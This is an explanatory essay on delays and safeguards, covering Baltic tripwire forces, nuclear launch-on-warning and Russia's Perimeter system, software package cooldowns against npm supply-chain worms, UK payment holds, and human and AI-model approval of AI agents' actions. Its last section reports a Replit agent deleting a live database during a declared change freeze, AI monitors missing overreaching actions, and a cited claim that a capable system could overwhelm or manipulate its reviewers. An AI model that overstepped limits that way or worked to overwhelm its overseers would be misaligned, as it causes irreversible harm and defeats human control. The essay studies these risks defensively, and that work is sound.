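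The first study supports placing tanks in Poland or Germany to defend the Baltic states, and the second supports placing soldiers in the Baltic states themselves. Their results may differ partly because they measure different things. Gartzke and Kagotani's measure uses spending, so it cannot distinguish a tank crew from a clerk. In both studies, troops can look like a cause of trouble because the United States sends them to places that are already dangerous. Gartzke and Kagotani tested for this and found no sign of it. Both studies rely mostly on disputes far smaller than an invasion, because invasions of American allies are rare.

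Frederick and colleagues also studied about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed forces to the region involved. A little more than a quarter of them led to major fighting, compared with about two thirds of all crises, and none of those in which it sent ground forces did. This is weak support for keeping troops at home until they are needed, because ground forces travel slowly and the United States generally sent them where it already had bases. Frederick and colleagues doubt that such deployments could prevent a sudden fait accompli by a strong opponent. The countries that received help were no more likely to get what they wanted from the crisis, so the deployments seem better at preserving a situation than at reversing one.

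### From tripwire to delay

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the old plan hard to defend politically. Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, told journalists that June that NATO planned to let Russia overrun the Baltic states and liberate them after 180 days. By then, Ukrainians had seen how much harm a few weeks of Russian occupation could do. At a summit in Madrid the same month, NATO leaders agreed to enlarge the battalions to brigades "where and when required".

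Canada, Britain and Germany, which lead NATO's forces in the Baltic states, have strengthened them in different ways. Canada built up a multinational brigade in Latvia. Britain chose to keep most of the soldiers assigned to Estonia at home, ready to fly out in a crisis, which saves money but depends on timely warning. Germany first planned something similar for Lithuania, then decided in 2023 to station an armored brigade there permanently.

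The German brigade in Lithuania should have about 2,000 soldiers and civilian staff by the end of 2026 and close to 5,000 a year later, according to Daily Baltic's *Germany plans to move most brigade troops to Lithuania in 2027* (2026). Most will move in the second half of 2027 to a new base at Rūdninkai, south of Vilnius. Banser's *Germany struggles to recruit personnel for its Lithuania brigade* (2026) reported mounting staffing problems in June, and Defense Minister Boris Pistorius has since ordered compulsory postings, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Litauen*. Pistorius visited Lithuania at the start of December to review the preparations, according to ABC News' *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year* (2026).

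At full strength, the brigade would be one of the three heavy brigades that Shlapak and Johnson wanted. It would not be on the route to Tallinn or Riga, where RAND's Russian players usually attacked, but it would be well placed against the attack that Kofman thought more likely, because the land route from Poland enters the Baltic states through Lithuania.

The Baltic governments are also building obstacles. In January 2024 they agreed on the Baltic Defence Line, a system of bunkers, anti-tank barriers and stores of mines and wire near their borders with Russia and Belarus. All three then withdrew from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, effective December 2025. The obstacles should slow vehicles and force them onto fewer roads, where artillery and aircraft can find them.

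A ditch delays an invader until engineers bridge it, which may take only hours if nobody is shooting at them. The line therefore makes the brigades more useful but cannot replace them. Unlike a garrison deep inside the country, the line is at the border, so it could slow a small land grab as well as a full invasion.

### American troops leave and return

As Germany moved troops in, the United States withdrew some of its own. It had rotated heavy battalions through Lithuania since 2019, but in June 2026 about 1,000 American soldiers left the country without being replaced. This followed the Trump administration's cancellation of the movement of some 5,000 troops to Poland, some of whom were about to board their flights. Apps (2026) reported in *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* that the American force in Estonia had fallen below 100, barely a sixth of its size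 the winter before.

Apps suggests that Washington may have wanted fewer soldiers at risk if fighting broke out. If so, it was deliberately undoing the tripwire. A government that withdraws its troops when the danger grows also gives an attacker a reason to create a crisis and wait for them to leave.

American troops returned to Lithuania in the autumn. Daily Baltic's *Two US Army battalions arrive in Lithuania for new rotation* (2026) describes a heavy battalion for armored reconnaissance and security, and an engineering battalion, which replaced an artillery unit. Together they bring the American force back above 1,000 troops. According to Daily Baltic's *US begins rotation in Lithuania, with two battalions due by mid-November* (2026), the engineers will help build the Baltic Defence Line, so part of the force is there to help delay an attacker for longer.

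The nine-month deployment would end around August 2027, just as the main German move is due. President Gitanas Nausėda has said the rotations will continue after that (Sytas 2026, *Lithuanian president says US troop rotations will continue beyond latest deployment*). But he expects the total number of American troops in Europe to fall, and the Pentagon has been considering withdrawing up to 40,000, according to Zoria (2026), *Lithuania gets its US tank battalion back*.

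Lithuania has offered to host American troops permanently and has sent Washington proposals for a base. BNS's *Gitanas Nausėda naujos JAV rotacijos karių sutikime* (2026) reports that talks continue. A permanent base would be harder to abandon quietly than a rotation.

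## Nuclear forces that can answer after a surprise attack

A government under nuclear attack would have minutes to respond, compared with the days NATO would have to save the Baltic capitals. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile fired from a submarine takes about 15, or perhaps 10 if the submarine is close to shore. In that time an attacker might destroy the leaders, communications and weapons that its victim needs to retaliate. If the attacker could destroy enough of them, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

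Nuclear powers have two main ways to answer a surprise attack. One is launch on warning, which means firing back after satellites and radars detect incoming missiles but before they land. The other is to make sure that enough weapons survive the attack, along with some way of ordering their use. A country that can do the second can take hours or days to reply, so the attacker gains much less from being fast.

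### Six minutes for the president

To launch on warning, a country must fire its missiles before the attacker's missiles land. Suppose officers need five minutes to detect and assess an attack, and missile crews need four to receive the order and fire. If the incoming missiles take 15 minutes to arrive, the president has six minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, also give six minutes as the most a president may have. Unlike a bomber, a launched missile cannot turn back if the warning proves false.

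The warning is also more likely to be false than it seems. Suppose the system wrongly reports a massive attack once every ten years, and a real surprise attack comes once every thousand. Then about 99 percent of alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. But if a severe crisis raises the chance of a real attack in a given week to 1 percent, an alarm that week is real about five times in six. Leaders would have good reason to believe it, yet launching in response would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in six.

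### Weapons that can wait

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued against the common assumption of the 1950s that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. To retaliate, a force has to survive the first attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory and get through the defenses there. Failure at any stage would prevent retaliation.

Deterrence therefore depends on the number of weapons left after an attack. A country with 1,000 missiles in silos has 50 left if the enemy can destroy 95 percent of them. A country with only 200 missiles, two thirds of them on submarines hidden at sea, has more than 130 left. The surviving force need not be large. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to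 survive and thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

A hidden submarine still needs an order to fire, and the people who could give it may be dead. In Britain, each new prime minister therefore writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine keeps its letter in a safe. If a commander concludes, after a series of checks, that an attack has destroyed the British government, they open the letter and follow its instructions. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

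The letters can deter even though their contents are secret, whereas Schelling's house buyer had to make sure the seller knew about the bet. A prime minister who privately orders no retaliation deters an enemy just as well as one who orders it, provided the secret holds. Even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack, as over Berlin.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and chose to absorb an attack before replying. Its radars could not see American missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision, and the American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet ones in their silos. The greater danger was an attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes the procedure that Soviet planners developed:

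1. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order.
2. If the warning system reports an attack, the General Staff connects the political and military leaders on a secure line. They can send a "preliminary command", which launches nothing. It opens the channels for a launch order and authorizes at least one reserve command post to issue the order under certain conditions.
3. The General Staff waits for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order a launch or decide against it.
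4. If the reserve post confirms the explosions but can reach neither the leaders nor the General Staff's central post, it can issue the order itself.
5. The order goes out by several routes. One of them, Perimeter, fires command rockets that fly over the country and broadcast the order to the missiles. Those that have survived in their silos launch without any action by their crews.

People often call the whole procedure "Perimeter" or "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union tested part of it on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which launched a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew toward the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence saw two launches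 40 minutes apart and at first noticed nothing unusual.

Perimeter could also make Soviet leaders less likely to launch in haste. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, considered this one of its main benefits.

### How much of it is automatic

Accounts disagree about step 4. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, wrote that only a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures". In his account, electronic devices detected the explosions and the loss of contact, then formed the launch order themselves. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' site HFUnderground, instead describes a machine that transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker. In that version, the system shut itself down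 if the line to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack.

Podvig relies on Soviet documents, which are better evidence on this point. They show that officials in the 1980s proposed a fully automatic mode for use during a crisis. Moscow would have told its adversary when it switched the mode on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The proposal did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but Podvig does not know how much freedom that person had.

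The Soviet Union also made no attempt to explain its procedure to the United States, which limited its value as a deterrent.

In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to document a large upgrade of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for the site. Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) accepts the evidence of an upgrade but objects to the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the bunker shows that it never closed.

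A retired general who took part in the work has written that the system can now run in either "automated" or "automatic" mode. Podvig replies that it already could in the 1980s, and that the difference at the bunker is small. An officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than a wire from the light to the lock would. Podvig worries more about automation at step 2, where computers assess the warning before the leaders decide on the preliminary command.

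### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defense showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

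The Soviet system had similar failures. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran a training program without telling headquarters. The resulting false alarm of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and officers canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signaled one American launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely and would involve far more missiles, and that the new satellite system was still unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

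Podvig thinks people exaggerate the danger of the 1983 false alarm when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, because officers higher up would probably have recognized the error too. Even if they hadn't, the Soviet leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions that never came. On this account, the incident is weak evidence of a narrow escape but fairly strong evidence that a slow procedure can survive a false alarm. Under launch on warning, the leaders would have had to make an irreversible decision on the same information.

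Distrust of the equipment also helped. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet rocket-force command centers an order to go on combat alert, and the crews at all but one recognized it as a mistake. A better warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would be more likely to believe those that remained.

Russia may now rely less on waiting before it retaliates. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing, because the reasons for the Soviet choice to wait have not changed.

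### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

False alarms are more dangerous when each side also worries that the other might attack out of fear. Schelling gave the example of a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both may only want the burglar to leave, but each knows the other might shoot out of fear, which is a reason to shoot first.

Suppose a country rates the harm from being struck first at 100 and from peace at zero. If it strikes first, it destroys most of the enemy's weapons, and the enemy's weak reply does 60 units of harm. It is better off striking first if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 percent. If the enemy instead puts its weapons on submarines, a first strike destroys few of them and the reply does 95 units of harm. The country is then better off striking first only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 95 percent.

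The enemy benefits too, because it has less reason to fear an attack and so less reason to launch one. Each country should therefore want the other's weapons to be hard to destroy, even though those weapons are aimed at it.

The example also shows why keeping fewer missiles ready to fire may not help much. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, argues that cutting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's forces would be about as vulnerable to a first strike as before.

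### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 that new weapons were taking away the time the United States depended on. They cited an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it. Their proposal goes further than Perimeter, which carries out a single decision to retaliate.

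They also considered a stronger second-strike force, including missiles that move by road and rail, but objected that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not save most of those people either, because the missiles that would kill them would already be in the air. It could save lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

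O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Faster missiles do not make a submarine at sea easier to find, so the United States could still retaliate without speeding up the decision. Lowther and McGiffin themselves acknowledge that an AI system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go.

The United States has also had a slower version of a dead hand. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

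Automation could also help an aggressor. In an experiment reported in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), members of the British Parliament and the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more believable, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out.

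This is Schelling's bet with nuclear weapons, and it would make a fait accompli in the Baltic states even harder to reverse. But a survey cannot show what a cabinet would do. A real government would also have to believe that Moscow could not switch the system off, which is hard to prove about software.

### Flash war

Automated weapons could start a war long before anyone considers a nuclear launch. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, warned that militaries were racing toward machines that react faster than people can. He compared the danger to a flash crash in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and called it a "flash war". One side's drone might mistake a turn for an attack and fire, and the other side's drones might fire back within a second. Ships and missile batteries could join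 in before either headquarters understood what had happened.

Scharre thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and favors circuit breakers, according to the interviewer, Rodriguez. The 2010 pause in E-mini trading worked because every trade passed through the exchange's computer. Armies at war have no shared system that can stop both sides, and a country that halts only its own weapons lets the enemy attack while they are stopped. A more practical rule might let a machine shoot down an incoming missile but require a person's order to attack the site that launched it. The country would then stay defended while people find out what is happening.

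For nuclear weapons, governments have so far agreed only on a principle. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's summary contained similar language.

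The sentence covers the decision to launch but not the warning that leads to it, so an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on would satisfy it. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to change how they process, check and present information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. A president would then still be formally in control but have even less of those six minutes to think.

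The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI for nuclear purposes. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses have lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized nuclear use with AI in mind.

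## Waiting periods for software updates and bank payments

Most programmers have time to check a new version of somebody else's code before they use it, but their tools often install it within minutes of its release. People usually take hours or days to find and remove a malicious version. Since 2025, many of these tools have offered a "cooldown", a rule not to install any version until it reaches a set age. Similarly, a 2024 rule lets British banks hold suspicious payments for up to four business days.

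### How a poisoned package spreads

Programmers build on packages, bundles of code that other people publish in online libraries called registries. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A project may depend on hundreds of packages, so developers use programs such as GitHub's Dependabot to find new versions and propose updates. Anyone can install a new version seconds after its author publishes it, and nobody has to review it first, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Package managers need to cool down*.

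An attacker therefore needs only an author's login details to publish a malicious update. In September 2025, one attacker tricked an npm author into revealing theirs, then published poisoned versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The malicious code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in web apps. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, npm removed the poisoned versions after roughly two hours.

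Two hours is slow compared with the update tools. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a stolen account to publish a version of axios, another popular npm package, that gave them remote control of victims' computers. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot added it to a public project five minutes later. At least 895 public projects updated to the malicious version. In the projects that GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 formal requests to update. The projects accepted 95 of them, 50 with no human involved. One project received its request 40 minutes after the release and accepted it 16 minutes later.

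The 2025 npm worm Shai-Hulud spread without its author having to choose each victim. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and posted them publicly on GitHub. If it found a way into the developer's npm account, it added itself to their other packages and published new versions. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports more than 500 infected packages. According to the security company UpGuard, the first infection came on the evening of 14 September, and the public first heard of the worm two days later.

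A second version appeared on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that the worm could infect up to 100 packages with each stolen npm key. It infected 796 packages, many of them for several hours. The last new infection Datadog saw came at 6 p.m. UTC the same day.

In the formula from the bank example, T is now the time until somebody removes the poisoned version, and D is the cooldown. A project that waits three days won't install a poisoned version that is removed after two hours. Anyone can inspect the release during the cooldown, so the project doesn't have to check it itself.

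### How long to wait

The case for cooldowns depends on how quickly people find poisoned releases. In November 2025 the software engineer William Woodruff examined ten past attacks and found that in eight of them the attacker had less than a week to do damage, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of them. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 with a similar result. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, even a 24-hour wait filters out attacks like the one on axios.

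Both counts leave out undiscovered attacks and overrepresent famous packages, which many people watch, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of PyPI, gives some idea of what they miss. It describes a scanner that found 219 malicious packages missing from two major databases. Users had downloaded these packages 39,420 times in three months.

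An attacker can also outwait a cooldown. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent a long time winning the trust of its maintainer. Code that stays inactive for a month passes a seven-day cooldown unless somebody reads it closely, and GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against such attacks.

The package manager pnpm introduced a cooldown in September 2025, and npm's own tool followed in February 2026. Since version 11, pnpm has made users wait 24 hours by default, according to mcollina, whereas npm's cooldown is off unless users turn it on (JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*). Dependabot made a three-day cooldown its default in July 2026. In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the Rust language's package manager would offer an optional cooldown.

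Few projects used cooldowns before they became a default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them, or 9 percent, had turned on its cooldown, and none had dropped it entirely. Most chose seven days. In at least 43 cases, a security-checking program had prompted the change, so many developers may have followed a tool's advice instead of working out a waiting time themselves.

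Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the cooldowns prevented any infections. The inconvenience is easier to see. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide seven-day rule that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases. Even a useful rule would be expected to block mostly ordinary releases, because poisoned ones are rare, but developers are slightly inconvenienced every day for protection they may need once in several years.

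A cooldown must also cover every way code can arrive. Jurković enforced the rule on a server between the company and the registries, because a setting in one project does nothing when a developer installs a package outside it. In a case GitGuardian helped investigate, an AI coding agent on a machine outside the company's monitoring updated an experimental project's dependencies and downloaded malware. A new version of the worm in August 2026 could also infect the machines of developers who opened an infected project in certain editing tools, even if they installed no package.

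An attacker with a stolen key could add a malicious file to an old release, and a cooldown would treat the file as safe because the release is old. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, although nobody has confirmed such an attack there (SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026)). A cooldown can also fail if it measures age from the wrong date. For one type of code, Dependabot measured age from when the author last changed the code, so a version finished 100 days earlier but released only the day before would have passed a seven-day check.

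### If everyone waits, who notices?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that cooldowns work only because other people install the poisoned version first and suffer for it. If everybody waited seven days, the first victims would appear on the eighth day and the wait would achieve nothing.

The main reply is that people can find malicious code without running it on a victim's computer. Scanners download each new release and look for signs of an attack, such as hidden code that collects passwords. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day. One person could check that many alerts in a morning. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that an automated monitor alerted the lab's researchers when the worm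 returned in August 2026. The worm still infected more than 400 packages, because an alert does not remove anything by itself. A cooldown gives people time to act on the alert.

Scanners miss some malicious packages because they look for signs they were designed to detect, and an attacker can test a package against public scanners before releasing it. Paterson's objection therefore still has some force for new kinds of attack, which a victim may be the first to notice.

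When a worm spreads through software updates, developers who wait to install them also protect those who don't. Suppose each infected developer's packages infect three other developers before npm removes the packages. One infection leads to 3, then 9, then 27, and the fifth round has 243 new victims. If three quarters of developers wait until the infected packages are removed, each infection leads to fewer than one more on average, and the worm dies out.

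Paterson would rather put the delay in the registry, so that every new release waits in a public queue before anyone can install it. During the wait, scanners could examine the release and the registry could notify the package's authors. In many attacks the whole release is unauthorized, so an author who received an unexpected notice could stop it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. A queue would protect developers who forget to set a cooldown, and no one would be an unwitting tester. But it would need staff to decide which urgent fixes can skip it, and attackers would have good reason to disguise their releases as urgent fixes.

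### Security fixes that arrive late

Cooldowns are easy to set up, but *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) points out that they also make users wait longer for fixes to bugs and security flaws. Willison (2025), who favors cooldowns, grants that an attacker can use every extra hour of delay.

Most tools exempt known security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot still proposes those immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that Renovate, a similar program, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can also lift the wait when somebody publishes a security warning.

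These exemptions don't help until the warning is published, which usually happens after the fix is released. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that about 83 percent of npm vulnerabilities had a fix before anyone published the vulnerability, and that authors often release fixes without labeling them. Suppose an author quietly fixes a flaw on Monday and publishes a warning on Thursday. A project with a seven-day cooldown can't install the fix until Thursday, when the warning triggers the exemption. Until then, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and use it against the project. AI makes this more dangerous because a model can compare the two versions as soon as the new one appears, which few attackers had the time or skill to do for every package.

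The best waiting time depends on how quickly the risk from poisoned releases falls and the risk from late fixes grows. Suppose a company without a cooldown expects to lose $100,000 a year to poisoned releases, and defenders remove 70 percent of them within a day, 80 percent within three days and 85 percent within a week. Suppose each day of waiting also adds $2,000 a year in losses from late fixes. The first day saves $70,000 and costs $2,000. Extending the wait to three days saves another $10,000 and costs $4,000. Going from three days to seven saves $5,000 and costs $8,000, so three days is the best of these choices. If AI tripled the cost of late fixes to $6,000 a day, a one-day wait would be best. The numbers are invented, but if attackers find flaws faster while defenders find poisoned releases no faster, the best cooldown becomes shorter.

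Installing fixes quickly is also risky, because even a legitimate update can break a system. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update, meant to help its software recognize new attacks, that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost important systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so customers would have avoided the crashes if they had waited two hours before installing it.

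### Holding a suspicious payment

The bank in the earlier example delayed every payment to stop a thief who had broken into its systems. Britain's rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades a customer to send the money. The criminal may pretend to be a builder, a relative or the bank. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the customer is the one paying.

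British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer (*FG24/6* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator). The rule allows banks to delay a payment but doesn't require it (FCA, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024)). Banks have a reason to use it because another rule, which took effect three weeks before this one, requires them to reimburse victims of this type of fraud.

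The extra days let the bank investigate by questioning the customer and looking into the receiving account. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FCA's draft guidance listed warning signs such as a payment to a new recipient, an amount out of line with the customer's habits, or a receiving account that quickly passes money on. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* adds that banks should consider whether the customer is especially vulnerable to scams. The wait also gives the customer time to talk to a friend, or to call the builder on a number that did not come from the criminal.

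Unlike a cooldown, which applies to every new release, the hold applies only to payments that the bank suspects. If its checks miss a fraud, the money can leave within seconds. A criminal can also coach the victim to insist that the payment is genuine. The rule covers only sterling payments within the UK, so a criminal can avoid it by asking for a transfer abroad.

The rule's effect on fraud losses is hard to measure. The reimbursement requirement gave banks a reason to tighten all their checks around the time the rule took effect, so it could account for a change in the national total. Comparing banks could also mislead, because they choose which payments to hold and one that holds more may face more fraud. Banks' records would be better evidence, especially if they showed how many held payments proved fraudulent and how many customers later sent the money anyway. The Payments Association,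 a trade body, reported that the FCA planned to collect information on how banks use the power.

Holding suspicious payments also harms some honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are frauds worth £2,000 each. Its checks flag 60 of the frauds and one in every thousand honest payments. The bank then delays about 1,000 honest payers to stop at most £120,000 of fraud, so the hold is worthwhile only if the average delay costs an honest payer less than £120. For most people it probably costs much less, but a buyer who needs to pay a deposit that afternoon could lose a house. The bank has to explain the hold and cover any interest or late fees it causes, but that would not make up for losing the house.

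## Delays, halts and tripwires for AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, paying bills or answering customers. Like the bots that installed the poisoned version of axios, an agent can act before anyone has read what it is doing. The usual protection is an open-ended delay, in which the agent waits until a person approves its next step.

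### Asking permission

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks its user before it changes a file or runs a command. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless, because most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless. If seven requests in a hundred were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 percent. The share of bad requests that people refuse is more useful, and a company could measure it by mixing in requests it knows are bad. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends planting cases like these to keep reviewers alert.

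Evidence from other fields suggests that reviewers stop paying attention. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of hospital software's warnings about risky prescriptions. Many of the warnings were trivial, which teaches people to ignore the rest. Ghanem cites experiments in which both experts and novices stopped checking a machine that was usually right. Training did not fix this, but people became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied.

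Reviewers also run out of time. Suppose ten agents each ask for approval once a minute, and a careful decision takes two minutes. The reviewer can handle only 30 of the 600 requests that arrive each hour, and would have to decide one every six seconds to keep up. In a 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco, the software company SmartBear found that reviewers missed many more defects once they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that pace, the code an agent writes in an hour would take about ten hours to review if the agent writes 5,000 lines.

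*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) says that a highly capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers on purpose.

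Many people respond to approval prompts by turning them off. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, but it protects them only from harm that takes longer than their reaction time.

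An instruction to wait is a much weaker safeguard for an AI agent than an enforced delay. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a snapshot. Replit then began automatically separating test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### Approving in advance

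Some decisions can't wait for a person. A defender may have seconds to disconnect a computer that is sending stolen files to an attacker. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a list of actions that an accountable person has authorized beforehand. The machine may take these actions immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Every action on the list must be reversible within a time that the organization can tolerate. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even if there is no time to get it.

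Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would greatly reduce the reviewer's work. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, ten agents taking a total of 600 actions an hour would send the reviewer about five requests an hour instead of 600. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it could not always see what happened outside the conversation. Reversible actions that do little damage individually can also do a lot in bulk. For example, an attacker who tricks an agent into disconnecting every computer in a hospital can do serious harm before anyone reconnects them.

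Another option is to have a second AI model approve the agent's actions, which Claude Code has offered since March 2026. In Anthropic's tests on a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond the user's request, the second model let 17 percent through. The feature also has a circuit breaker that stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and the user then has to take over.

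A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Ghanem gives the share of errors that get through as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all tasks and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both models struggle with the same tasks. Suppose each model fails 80 percent of the time on the hardest tenth of tasks and 2 percent of the time on the rest. Each then fails about 10 percent of the time overall. If their failures were unrelated, about 1 percent of errors would get through. In fact 6.4 percent do, because the failures coincide.

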